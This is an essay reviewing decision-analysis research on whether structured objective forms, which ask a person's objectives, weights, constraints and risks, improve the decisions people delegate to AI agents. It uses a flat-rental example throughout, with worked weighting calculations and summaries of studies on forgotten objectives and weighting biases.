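# Do structured objective forms improve the decisions people delegate to AI?

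## What an objective form is and how to tell whether it helps

An objective form is a fixed set of questions about objectives, trade-offs, limits or risks that a person answers before delegating a decision. Decision analysts, who study how to choose well when aims conflict, have long asked managers and officials such questions. People now also use them when handing whole tasks to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser or an email account, and without approval at each step.

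Take a person who wants an AI agent to find and rent a flat. The usual way to ask is a free prompt, an instruction written with no set questions to answer: "Find me a one-bedroom flat near the centre for under £1,400 a month, and sign for it if it looks good." On an objective form the same request might come out like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What do you want from this decision? | Low rent, a short commute, quiet |
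| How much does each count? | Rent 0.5, commute 0.3, quiet 0.2 |
| What must the agent not do? | Go over £1,400 a month, or sign for longer than a year |
| What could go wrong? | The listing is a fake, or the street is calm at noon and loud at night |

The principal is the person who hands over the decision, and the delegate is the human or AI that decides or acts for the principal. Low rent, a short commute and quiet are objectives, things the principal wants the decision to achieve. The numbers are weights, which set how much each objective counts against the others over the range of flats on offer. The £1,400 ceiling is a constraint, a limit the delegate may not cross, whatever it would gain by doing so.

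### Ends and means

In the free prompt, the user asks for a flat "near the centre". People who ask for this usually want a short commute. If the user's office is on the ring road, an agent that takes the phrase literally will pass over a cheap flat ten minutes from work.

In *Value-Focused Thinking*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve something else. In his example of an oil pipeline, following the authorised safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which leads to fewer accidents and therefore fewer deaths. Only fundamental objectives belong in the comparison of options, because scoring the means as well counts the same thing twice. A renter who gives separate weights to "short commute" and "close to a station" gives the commute more weight than intended.

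No form can sort means from ends in advance for everybody, because the same objective can be a means for one person and an end for another. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of one student who wants more knowledge only for the pay rise it may bring and another who enjoys having it. A form therefore has to ask the principal both what they want and why.

### From the wish to the flat

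The principal answers questions about what they want in a flat, the agent receives instructions based on those answers, and the agent's actions lead to the flat the principal ends up living in. Each step can go wrong even if the others don't.

An objective form can miss some of what a person wants. Bond and colleagues found that people facing real and important choices left out nearly half of the objectives that they later recognised as their own. People also develop some objectives only after they have filled in the form. Jakob Nielsen, in *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects*, reports research at Google DeepMind on advanced users of AI, who discover their goals by experimenting and refine them as they go. A renter, for example, may realise that daylight matters only after seeing photographs of six dark flats.

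People then have to turn their answers into instructions, and they write differently for different readers. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two specifications (documents that gather the requirements for one piece of work) for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI. They gave the human colleague the aims and room to explore, but gave the AI step-by-step orders and compulsory check-ins because they expected it to follow instructions literally and miss their intent. In the flat search, that habit would turn "a short commute" into "search only within 800 metres of these three stations", again replacing an end with a means. Nobody carried out the specifications in the study, so it doesn't show which style produces better work.

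An agent can act badly even when its instructions are good. *Just Do It!?* (2026) reports that computer-use agents, which operate the buttons and menus on a screen for a user, consistently show what its title calls "blind goal-directedness". Agents also differ in whether they guess or ask when the instructions leave something out. Even if the agent does everything right, the landlord may withdraw or a bar may open downstairs. A careless decision can also lead to a good flat, which is one reason a handful of success stories is weak evidence that a form helps.

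### What a missing objective costs

The additive value model puts a number on a lost wish. It gives each option a total value V, the sum of weight times score over all the objectives:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v is the option's score on an objective, from 0 at the bottom of the range to 1 at the top, and w is the weight of that objective. The weights sum to 1. This is the standard form in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the UK's Government Analysis Function, though the guide runs its scores from 0 to 100. Suppose the agent has found two flats:

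| | Rent (weight 0.5) | Commute (0.3) | Quiet (0.2) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| Flat B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.61 |

Flat A is cheap but far out and noisy, and it scores 0.45 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.58. Flat B scores 0.25 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.61, so it wins narrowly.

Suppose the renter forgets to mention quiet. The other two weights, rescaled to sum to 1, become 0.625 for rent and 0.375 for commute. Flat A then scores 0.675 and flat B 0.5375, so the agent rents flat A. The agent also has no sign that the choice is close, since A's lead without quiet is more than four times as large as B's lead with quiet included.

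The harm from forgetting an objective depends on its weight. If the weights of rent and commute stay in a ratio of five to three, the two flats tie when quiet has a weight of about 0.16. A renter who gives quiet less weight than that would pick flat A anyway and loses nothing by forgetting it. Even the renter in the example loses only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding an objective therefore improves a decision only if it has enough weight, and the options differ enough on it, to change the choice.

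The model's limits also apply to a form. Adding scores lets a good one make up for a bad one, but a person who cannot sleep beside a main road does not want to trade quiet for lower rent, however low. In such cases, the Government Analysis Function suggests setting absolute minimum levels, which would appear on the form as constraints and rule out an option before any scores are added.

Adding scores also requires that the trade-off between any two objectives stays the same whatever happens on a third. According to the guide, a person who will not state a preference because "it depends" is a warning sign that this condition fails. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) gives a simple example. A buyer who gets a house at a low price has money left to give parties in the extra space. At a high price, the buyer has no money left for parties and the extra space is just more to clean,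 so no fixed number of points for space is right. Some analysts check for this problem before adding scores. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), the researchers showed stakeholders hypothetical options and asked whether strength on one objective could compensate for weakness on another. A form that has a field for each weight but nowhere to answer "it depends" omits this check.

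Decision analysts also designed these methods for people who make the final choice themselves. Keeney writes that quantitative analysis offers insight and that only people can make decisions. A manager who sees an absurd option ranked first can look for the missing objective before choosing, but a renter whose agent has authority to sign learns that an objective was missing only when the signed lease arrives.

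### The case for explicit goals

*Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration* (Tankelevitch and Rintel, 2026) offers a reason to expect that asking people for their objectives would help an AI agent. Tankelevitch and Rintel argue that as AI takes over more of the production, people are left with planning, directing and evaluating, which all depend on goals. Yet goals at work tend to stay implicit or unexpressed, or people confuse them with outputs, as when the goal of a project becomes "the slide deck". They reviewed commercial tools and concluded that these help people track goals but not articulate them, agree on them or use them in context. They want software to treat goals as "first-class abstractions", a programmer's term for things that a system stores and acts on in their own right, and they think now is a good time because generative AI can handle goals in ordinary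 language.

Their test case is the workplace meeting, where they say that stating goals early brings disproportionate value later, for people and for AI agents. Studies of meetings give this limited support. In *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025), 18 employees of a technology company discussed upcoming meetings with an AI assistant and became clearer about the meetings' purposes, challenges and conditions for success. They also found the conversation slow and effortful, and would have reserved it for important or uncertain meetings.

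Tankelevitch and Rintel then helped run a much larger test of a lighter tool. In *Nudging Attention to Workplace Meeting Goals* (Tankelevitch, Scott et al., 2026), the researchers randomly divided 361 employees into two groups and followed 7,196 of their meetings over two weeks. Five minutes before a meeting, one group received a short form for describing what success would look like, with ten goals to tick and room to add others. Both groups rated the meeting's effectiveness afterwards. The form made no statistically significant difference to the ratings (p = 0.36, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about a third of the time if the form did nothing). The researchers also found no effect when they estimated it for the meetings where people had used the form as intended.

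This result is disappointing for explicit goals, but it tests a weak version of the idea. Five minutes before a meeting is too late to change its agenda, and people answered more than half of the forms more than 15 minutes after receiving them, sometimes when the meeting had already started or finished. Most participants had not organised the meeting and could do little about its purpose. One said, "If all parties aren't prepared, meetings are still ineffective." Nobody in the experiment was delegating anything, so while it bears on whether stating goals helps the person who states them, it leaves open whether the statement helps a delegate who reads it.

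### What studies measure

A study of objective forms could have asked the renter for a rating, as the meeting experiment did, or used another measure. Six measures are common, and each can improve without the renter getting a better home.

| Measure | What the researcher records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How many of the principal's objectives are on the list | The agent ignores the added ones |
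| Confidence | How sure the principal feels about the request or the choice | Filling in a form feels thorough |
| Output quality | Marks for the agent's shortlist or report | The marker does not know what this renter cares about |
| Completion | Whether the agent finished the task | It signed for a bad flat |
| Compliance | Whether the agent respected the constraints | It rented nothing and so broke no rule |
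| Satisfaction | How pleased the principal is afterwards | The renter never saw the better flats that the agent passed over |

Some of these measures conflict. Every constraint removes flats from the search, so a fuller form may improve compliance but lower completion. Lower completion can be the right result if every flat on the market has something the renter would regret.

A gain measured on one set of data can also disappear on another. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026) examines what happens when a language model learns what a researcher will ultimately use its intermediate measurements for. The model's measurements shifted toward that purpose. Performance improved on data from before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, but not on later data. A test of objective forms on old cases, such as last year's flat listings, could therefore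 show a gain from stating the objective that will not carry over to new cases.

### What a fair test compares

In the flat example, the completed form would probably get a better result than the free prompt, since it mentions noise and the prompt does not. Adding "somewhere quiet, please" to the free prompt would have the same effect, so the comparison shows only that an agent does better when it is told about noise. Experiments that compare a detailed prompt with a vague one, both written by a researcher, make the same kind of comparison. They measure how much the added information helps the agent. They do not show that a form would have drawn the information out of a real person, or that the person would have left it out otherwise.

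The average gain from a form can be much smaller than the gain from mentioning a preference. Suppose that mentioning quiet is worth 0.03 to each renter, as in the example, and that 80 per cent of renters mention it in a free prompt and 90 per cent on a form. The form then gains 0.03 for one renter in ten, an average of 0.003 per renter, before subtracting the time spent filling it in. If only 20 per cent mention quiet in a free prompt, the average gain is 0.021, seven times as much. An experiment with researcher-written prompts would report 0.03 in both cases.

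A fair test therefore needs people who have a decision of their own to delegate. It randomly assigns them to a form, a free prompt, or a conversation in which the AI asks the questions, and gives all of them the same agent and the same flats to choose from. Each group must also spend the same amount of time, because if people spend ten minutes on a form and thirty seconds on a prompt, a better result from the form may only show that ten minutes of thought are useful. Somebody then has to judge the flat against what the renter wanted. The form's answers cannot be the standard, because any objective missing from the form would also be missing from the assessment.

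Asking everyone separately what they wanted solves that problem but creates another, because the question is itself a small objective form. In a two-week experiment by Tankelevitch and colleagues, both groups reported clearer goals at the end than at the start. Members of the control group, who had only rated meetings afterwards, described thinking more about goals before meetings. The researchers concluded that the rating survey had worked as an intervention. They may well be right, but both groups did the ratings, so the experiment cannot separate the survey's effect from a general drift in how people answer the same question twice. For the flat, it is safer to ask every renter what they wanted only after the agent has finished, and to ask some months later whether they would take the same flat again.

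## Listing objectives: what people leave out

The first question on the flat form is "What do you want from this decision?" Bond and colleagues measured how well people answer that kind of question about decisions of their own. Their three studies followed the same four steps:

1. Participants wrote down, without help, every objective that mattered to them in the decision.
2. They read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, which the researchers had compiled, and ticked the ones that were relevant to them.
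3. They compared the two lists and marked each ticked item that meant the same as something they had written.
4. They ranked or rated the ticked objectives by importance.

A recognised objective is an item that a person ticked as relevant on the master list but did not match to anything they had listed unaided. Participants did the matching themselves. One broad entry could match several items, so a student who wrote "career" could match it to every career item.

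### About half

In the first study, MBA students from eight American universities imagined that they were still choosing a business school. The exercise took about 15 minutes, and 62 of the 84 students completed it correctly. On average they listed 7.4 objectives and ticked 13.6 of the 28 on the master list. They had thought of 6.0 of these themselves and recognised the other 7.6 only when they saw the master list.

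The students then ranked their ten most important objectives. 71 per cent had missed at least one of their own top five, and 10 per cent had missed the most important one. The average student missed only 1.4 of the top five. If importance had made no difference to what came to mind, the average would have been about 2.8, since 56 per cent of all the ticked objectives were ones the students had recognised but not thought of themselves. The students were therefore more likely to think of an objective if it was important to them.

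They also ranked the objectives minutes after learning which ones they had thought of, so they may have favoured their own ideas. In the second study, 70 executive MBA students picked their top ten in class but ranked them by email about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which were their own. This time 35 per cent had missed their most important objective and 79 per cent had missed one of the top five. Within the top ten, the objectives they had missed had an average rank of 5.8, against 5.1 for the ones they had listed themselves.

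Both groups had already chosen a school. The third study used a decision that was still open, the choice of a summer internship, and gave students a week to think about their objectives. The researchers sent a reminder partway through and encouraged them to consult other people. The 28 students who finished did no better:

| Decision | People | Objectives they listed themselves | Objectives they only recognised |
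|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, already chosen | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive MBA, already chosen | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship, still open | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Bond and colleagues also describe a case from business. In the mid-1990s Seagate Technology, then the world's largest maker of disc drives, was building a software company out of about a dozen firms it had bought. Keeney interviewed 12 of the executives for about an hour each. He prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders, society and their own careers, and then sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 per cent. Only half of the executives had named increasing shareholder value.

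The executives' 36 per cent is not comparable with the student figures, because the 39 objectives are everything that any of the 12 executives mentioned. Interviewing more people would have lengthened the list and lowered each person's share. The managers later agreed as a group that the list described what the company wanted, but nobody ticked the items one by one. The case is therefore stronger evidence that colleagues think of different objectives than that each of them forgot 25.

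### Forgetting or suggestion

Ticking a box takes little effort, and most items on a master list sound reasonable. The students might have listed everything they cared about and then ticked a few extra items to look thorough, or they might have rushed the first step.

Bond and colleagues checked whether students left objectives out because they rushed, by comparing the number each student listed with the number the student later recognised. If rushing were the cause, the students who listed the fewest should have recognised the most. Instead, the correlation in the first study was slightly positive (0.18, not statistically significant). This check is weak because a conscientious student may both list more and tick more, which would hide the effect of rushing.

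Their check on importance is better. In the internship study, students rated the importance, from 1 to 9, of every objective they had ticked, and the researchers added two others to the rating email. One was a bogus objective that had not been on the master list, "allows me to mentor other employees", and the other was on the list but only five people had ticked it. The bogus objective averaged 2.9 and the unpopular one 4.7. Recognised objectives averaged 6.8, close to the 7.4 for objectives that people had listed themselves. People who had ticked boxes at random would not have produced that pattern.

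However, the bogus objective appeared only at the rating stage, so the study does not show how many students would have ticked it on the master list. The students also gave their ratings after reading the list, so a recognised objective may be one they already had but forgot, or one they formed while reading. The method cannot distinguish between the two. In the first two studies, the researchers could have checked whether the recognised objectives had influenced the choice of school, but they did not.

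The wording of the master list can also inflate the number of objectives people appear to miss. The internship list has separate items for enhancing a résumé, working at a respected company, taking pride in a prestigious internship and becoming more attractive to employers. If a student wrote "looks good to employers" and matched it to one of these, the other three could be counted as objectives the student recognised but had not listed. Bond and colleagues note that some students matched very generously, which has the opposite effect. One paired "provides an enjoyable environment" with an item about networking contacts. Bond and colleagues believe that, on balance, their figures understate what people miss.

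They may be right, but they also counted means and ends together, and a better résumé is mostly a means to a job. The "nearly half" figure therefore depends on how finely the list divides objectives. The finding that people overlook objectives they consider important is much more secure than that figure.

### Getting people to list more

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) studied why people leave out objectives and how to help them list more. They first asked students to list their objectives for buying a poster, then showed them a master list and asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49 per cent said in one way or another that their thinking had been too narrow, and 36 per cent that it had been too shallow.

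The researchers then returned to the 2008 data and sorted each master list into four themes to look for narrow thinking. In the first study, students listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their best theme, the one where they listed most, and 0.58 in their worst. Bond and colleagues calculated that these figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36 if themes made no difference. But they identified each student's best and worst themes from the results themselves, which creates a gap even if students aren't thinking narrowly. If a student cares about three objectives in each of four themes and has a 50% chance of remembering each one, the average is 1.5 per theme, but the best theme will average 2.35 and the worst 0.65. This effect accounts for most of the gap in the data, so the analysis is poor evidence of narrow thinking.

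The three experiments are more informative. In the first, 20 doctoral students listed their objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then saw a page with five categories, such as "personal objectives after graduating", under which they could add more. On average, they listed 7.25 objectives at first and then added 4.5. The experiment had no comparison group, so the gain could have come from the categories or just from having a second try.

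The second experiment dropped the second try and gave each of 158 new MBA students one of three versions of the opening question about choosing a business school. One version had only blank lines, one divided the lines into categories, and one began with four sample objectives.

Students given categories listed more objectives but missed just as many. They listed an average of 12.7, against 9.2 for students given blank lines, but both groups later recognised an average of 7.9 objectives that they had missed. The students with categories seem to have split the same objectives into smaller ones.

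Seeing the samples made students miss more objectives, and they later recognised 10.8 that they had left out. Bond and colleagues connect this with a known memory effect, in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. Their choice of samples may have contributed, since three of the four were school reputation, school ranking and faculty reputation.

In the third experiment, 295 students on a decision-making course listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six requests to add to the list. One request only asked them to review it. The other five began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, that the missing ones are just as important as those listed, and that most people can find more without much extra effort.

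| Request | Objectives added, on average | Share of people who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then "add any" | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then "add at least three" | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then "add at least six" | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then "add at least nine" | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then "add any", with four categories | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning had by far the largest effect, increasing the number of objectives people added fivefold. A numerical target also helped, with people adding roughly one extra objective for every three requested. Adding categories to the warning made no reliable difference. People rated the objectives they added about as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28 out of 9), so the additions were not just trivial.

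This result also undermines the earlier conclusion that lack of effort was not the problem. After a short paragraph of encouragement, people who had apparently finished listed about three more objectives. But the table counts what people wrote, and in the business-school experiment people wrote more objectives without missing any fewer. Bond and colleagues do not report how many objectives each of the six groups still missed, only that many more turned up on the master list, even after the requests that worked best.

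The experiments suggest that an objective form should begin with blank lines and no examples, not even grey sample text inside the boxes. The next screen should tell people that they have probably missed something important and ask for a specific number of additions, because a "Review your answers" button would probably achieve very little. Bond and colleagues suggest asking people to add about as many objectives as they have already listed.

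Categories can come after that. For a flat, they might be the rooms, the building, the street and the contract. The master list should come last so that it doesn't limit what people think of for themselves. The form in the meeting experiment by Tankelevitch and colleagues gave people ten goals to tick from the start, which is quicker but loses whatever they might have written unprompted.

### From a longer list to a better choice

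Bond and colleagues acknowledge in their 2008 paper that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. A hypothetical example suggests how large the effect might be. Suppose a student choosing between two internships has 15 equally weighted objectives but has listed only seven. Suppose also that each internship's scores on different objectives are independent and follow a bell curve. The internship with the higher total on the seven listed objectives will then also have the higher total on all 15 about 74 per cent of the time. Adding three of the missing objectives raises this to about 80 per cent.

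So listing three more objectives would correct about one choice in sixteen, and in many of those cases the wrong option would have been nearly as good. The gain is smaller still if internships that are good in one respect tend to be good in the others. It is larger when objectives conflict, as low rent and quiet often do, because an option chosen for the listed objective then tends to do badly on the missing one.

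Listing objectives may do more good earlier, when people are thinking up options. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, report five studies of important personal decisions. In the first, people thought of fewer than half of their options when these were not obvious, and the options they missed were on average as good as the ones they found. In the other four, using objectives as prompts increased the number and quality of the options people created. Siebert (2016) found that the prompts improved the options of experienced and inexperienced people alike. Such prompts are less useful to a renter, whose options are mostly on a listings site already, than to somebody wondering how to leave a career.

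How people use the objectives also matters. Butler, Scherer and Reiter-Palmon (2003), in *Effects of Solution Elicitation Aids and Need for Cognition*, gave 120 students the case of Carol, a junior lawyer whose boss has given her worse assignments since she turned him down. Her two objectives are to end the harassment and to stay on good terms with the firm. Some students saw one objective, wrote down solutions, and then did the same for the other. Some saw both objectives at once, and some saw neither.

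Students who saw the objectives one at a time produced the most solutions, and the most that judges thought would achieve both. Students who saw both together produced no more of these effective solutions than students who saw neither, but a larger share of their solutions was effective. The one-at-a-time group also wrote in two rounds, though, and the experiments on listing suggest that a second attempt helps by itself. The researchers supplied the objectives, and the students didn't have to choose a solution or live with the consequences.

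*Enhancing career choice motivation and self-efficacy in high school students* describes a recent school trial of a course that teaches students to define their objectives, find alternatives and compare them. According to *CareerChoice*, MaxiBecker's online repository for the study, 157 students took part and the intervention group had two days of training. But the outcomes named in the study's title are students' motivation and their belief in their own ability to choose, and a student can gain both and still pick the wrong career. Because the course teaches all three skills together, the trial also can't isolate the effect of listing objectives.

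### When AI writes the list

Bond and colleagues noted in 2008 that master lists take time to make and are rarely available. A language model can now write one for almost any decision in seconds. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert tested how good such lists are. They asked GPT-4o mini for objectives in six settings where decision analysts had already published a careful set, such as evacuating large buildings and designing self-driving vehicles. They scored the results from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and analysts from the original studies reviewed the scores.

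Most of the objectives were good individually, with medians of 6.25 for being easy to understand and 5 for being possible to measure. As sets they were poor, with medians of 2.75 for completeness, 3 for avoiding double counting and 2 for conciseness. The model usually produced 20 objectives, many of them means rather than ends. For self-driving vehicles, it included minimising response time, which matters mainly for safety, but left out speed and comfort. A longer prompt that explained the difference between means and ends, and asked for ends only, barely helped.

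In two of the settings, Simon and Siebert also gave the model advice on how to think of objectives and an expert critique of its first attempt. Together, the advice and critique cut the sets to six objectives and raised the score for avoiding double counting to 5, but completeness reached only 4 in one setting and 4.5 in the other.

GPT-4o mini was a small model even at the time, and far stronger ones have since replaced it, so the scores are weak evidence of how good a list people can get today. Keeney read the two lists for building evacuation and already thought they were "better than most individuals could create", though not fit for a formal analysis.

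Simon and Siebert left out personal decisions because tastes differ too much for there to be an expert list to compare with. They also did not test whether the AI's objectives improved anyone's decisions. They cite a study from before ChatGPT, in which Lieder and colleagues (2022) found in three settings that people preferred randomly selected goals to goals generated with AI. Simon and Siebert advise people to write their own list before they see the AI's, so that it does not anchor them. This advice agrees with the experiments on sample objectives.

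If an AI's list is only meant to jog a renter's memory, many of its faults are tolerable. Twenty overlapping suggestions take a minute to read, and one of them may be something the renter forgot, such as daylight. But the renter has to merge overlapping items among those they ticked before assigning weights, to avoid double counting.

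## Stating how much each objective matters

The second question on the flat form is "How much does each count?" The renter in the example answered 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for quiet. The value model uses these numbers only as exchange rates, not as a general ranking of the renter's priorities. They determine how much extra quiet makes up for a given increase in rent, but only once somebody has specified the range of rents, in pounds, and the range of noise levels that the scores from 0 to 1 cover.

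*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of a job-hunter whose most important goal is a high salary. This person would still turn down an otherwise worse job that paid 10 Finnish marks more, because such a small difference in salary wouldn't outweigh the job's disadvantages.

### Importance ratings and swing weights

The quickest way to get weights is to ask for them directly. In a direct importance rating, people rank their objectives, give the top one 100 points, and score the others relative to it. They can do this without knowing anything about the options. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected such ratings for a choice between cars, and told participants to ignore the data on the cars and consider only price, mileage, performance and style in general.

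Swing weighting asks about changes instead. Suppose the rents on offer run from £1,000 to £1,400, the commutes from 15 to 55 minutes, and the streets from silent to a main road. The renter then goes through these steps:

1. Imagine a flat that is worst on everything: £1,400, 55 minutes, on the main road.
2. Choose the one thing to improve first, from its worst level to its best. The renter picks rent, and the swing from £1,400 to £1,000 gets 100 points.
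3. Choose what to improve next, and so on until every objective has a rank. Here commute comes second and quiet third.
4. Compare each of the other swings with the first. Cutting the commute from 55 minutes to 15 is worth 60 per cent as much as the £400, so it gets 60 points. Moving from the main road to the silent street gets 40.
5. Divide by the total of 200, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The renter can check these weights by converting them to money. If 0.5 covers £400 a month, and each pound of rent matters as much as the next, then the 0.2 for quiet is worth £160 a month and the 0.3 for commute is worth £240. A renter who would never pay an extra £160 a month for a silent street can lower the weight for quiet. A direct rating of 0.2 for "quiet" can't be checked this way because it doesn't specify what the 0.2 is a fraction of.

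### When the range changes

Now suppose the cheap flats disappear and the rents on offer run only from £1,300 to £1,400. The rent swing is a quarter of its former size, so its weight should fall to a quarter of 0.5, or 0.125. The other two stay at 0.3 and 0.2. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights become 0.20 for rent, 0.48 for commute and 0.32 for quiet. In general, if t is the new range of an objective divided by its old range, then

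new wᵢ = tᵢwᵢ / (t₁w₁ + t₂w₂ + … + tₙwₙ)

The renter's tastes haven't changed at all, and £50 is worth what it was before. Only the scale has moved, since a full point on rent used to mean £400 and now means £100. Keeping the old weights can be expensive:

| | Rent (score) | Commute score | Quiet score | V, old weights | V, corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | £1,300 (1.0) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
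| Flat D | £1,350 (0.5) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

An agent using the old weights rents flat C, which saves the renter £50 a month but gives up a shorter commute and a quieter street. Based on the renter's original answers, those were worth £184 a month.

People hardly ever make this correction themselves. In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) asked students to weight six attributes of apartments and of sites for a gas plant, and told them to take the ranges into account. The students then weighted the attributes again with one range changed in each problem, such as a maximum of 15 break-ins per year instead of 20. Twenty students followed the instructions, which gave 40 revised weights. Nineteen of these moved in the right direction, about as many as would by chance, and one was correct.

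The changes required in the first experiment were small, so random variation in the answers could have hidden a real adjustment. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt therefore made the second experiment very simple. Cars differed only in fuel economy and weight, and the experimenter assigned two-thirds of the importance to fuel economy. Every car's fuel economy then doubled, which also doubled the gap between the best and worst cars, so the importance of fuel economy should have risen to 0.8. Of 34 students asked whether the importance of each objective should change, 24 said no and five gave exactly 0.8. Another group was told that a change was needed but did no better: 14 adjusted in the wrong direction and seven in the right one. The researchers suspected that the wording may have confused them. Adjusting someone else's priorities is also partly an algebra problem, but a renter filling in a form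 would face the same problem.

People adjust their weights to a new range much more with swing weighting than with direct importance ratings. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods. Researchers score the results on an index where 1 means full adjustment to a new range and 0 means none. By Monat's account, direct importance ratings scored 0.12 and swing weights 0.62. Trade-off questions, which ask how much of one thing would make up for a given change in another, scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found too little adjustment with both methods they tested, with an average score of 0.34.

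Even an adjustment of 0.62 may be too low. Monat gives the example of a buyer who puts 0.7 of the weight on price and is choosing among three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive car is much better than the cheapest on everything else, and a $200 difference is negligible at that price, but with this adjustment the model still ranks the cheapest first.

Not all the evidence agrees. In a 1990 study by Goldstein, cited in Monat's review, students choosing apartments did shift their weights as the spread of rents varied. Beattie and Baron (1991) found no response to ranges in five of their six experiments, but a substantial one in the sixth, which used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants could not connect with anything they knew. That exception suggests that people usually fail to adjust because they already have a range in mind from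 experience. Someone who calls rent "very important" is probably thinking of the ordinary spread of rents, and sees no reason to revise the statement when today's listings are close in price.

Monat proposes accepting this and using a fixed scale instead. The buyer names an excellent price (scored 10) and a terrible one (scored 0), regardless of what is on sale, and then gives ordinary importance ratings. In an experiment with 42 people and three cars priced within $200 of one another, this method never ranked the worst car above the middle one, while swing weights did so for 14 per cent of people. With televisions, the error rate for swing weights was 23 per cent, and with guitars the two methods did about equally well. Participants also found importance ratings easier.

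This result is weaker evidence than it looks because Monat chose cases where swing weighting was likely to fail. Also, the price scale ran from about $18,000 to $31,000, so a $200 difference hardly affected the scores and almost any weights would have given the right order. The experiment therefore can't show that the importance ratings were accurate. Monat concedes that nobody has confirmed that people have such a scale in mind when they rate importance, and von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than others.

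Still, fixed endpoints suit delegation because a renter fills in the form before the agent has searched. Swing weighting needs the range of available options, which isn't known at that point. In practice, the form can print the endpoints beside the question ("How much does it matter to you whether the rent is £1,000 or £1,400?"), and software can apply the formula above once the agent knows what is available. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt describe a precedent from 1977, when Otway and Edwards recalculated experts' weights for nuclear waste sites because the actual sites covered much narrower ranges than the experts had considered.

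### Splitting one objective into several

Weights also depend on how finely a form divides the objectives. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the same three objectives, broken down into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though the effect was somewhat weaker with those that inferred the weights from judgements of whole options. The researchers suggest that details make an objective more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

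In the flat example, the renter gave 100, 60 and 40 points to rent, commute and quiet. If the form splits quiet into "no traffic noise" and "no noisy neighbours", a consistent renter would divide the 40 points between them. But 20 points seems too few for something as unpleasant as noisy neighbours, so the renter might write 35 and 30 instead. Quiet then has 65 of the 225 points, which raises its share of the total weight from 0.20 to 0.29.

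Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice*, found five experimental studies of splitting, all of which reported differences between split and unsplit weights. Pöyhönen objected that the earlier studies had averaged over large groups, which cannot show that any individual is biased. In a later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) found that splitting does change individuals' weights but can lower them as well as raise them. They argue that people's numbers mostly reflect the order of their preferences and understate the gaps between them. If so, the weights change when the numbers are made to sum to 1, because every extra line on the form takes a share.

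Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) give a similar explanation in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. They argue that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little, and they built a model to correct for this. Marttunen and colleagues looked for these biases in 61 real environmental and energy decisions. They found no general tendency towards equal weights, but weights seemed to depend on whether some branches had more sub-objectives than others. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because analysts may break down an objective further when it matters more.

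Warning people about splitting bias isn't enough to prevent it. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tested instruction and training with local residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. Marttunen and colleagues cite it as one of two studies where the bias persisted even though people had been told to avoid it. Some analysts instead ask people to weight the main objectives before showing them the details.

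On an objective form, trying to get a fuller list causes this problem. A renter who ticks "low rent", "low bills" and "small deposit" on a master list may end up with an agent that gives money more weight than the renter does. That is a second reason, besides double counting, to merge related items before asking for weights.

### Preferences that the question helps to make

Some psychologists doubt that a renter always has weights for a question to measure. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic argues that people often work out what they prefer while answering, and that the way they are asked helps shape the answer. The classic evidence is preference reversal. When people are offered one bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize, many choose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. The two answers would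 agree if people were reporting values they already had for the bets.

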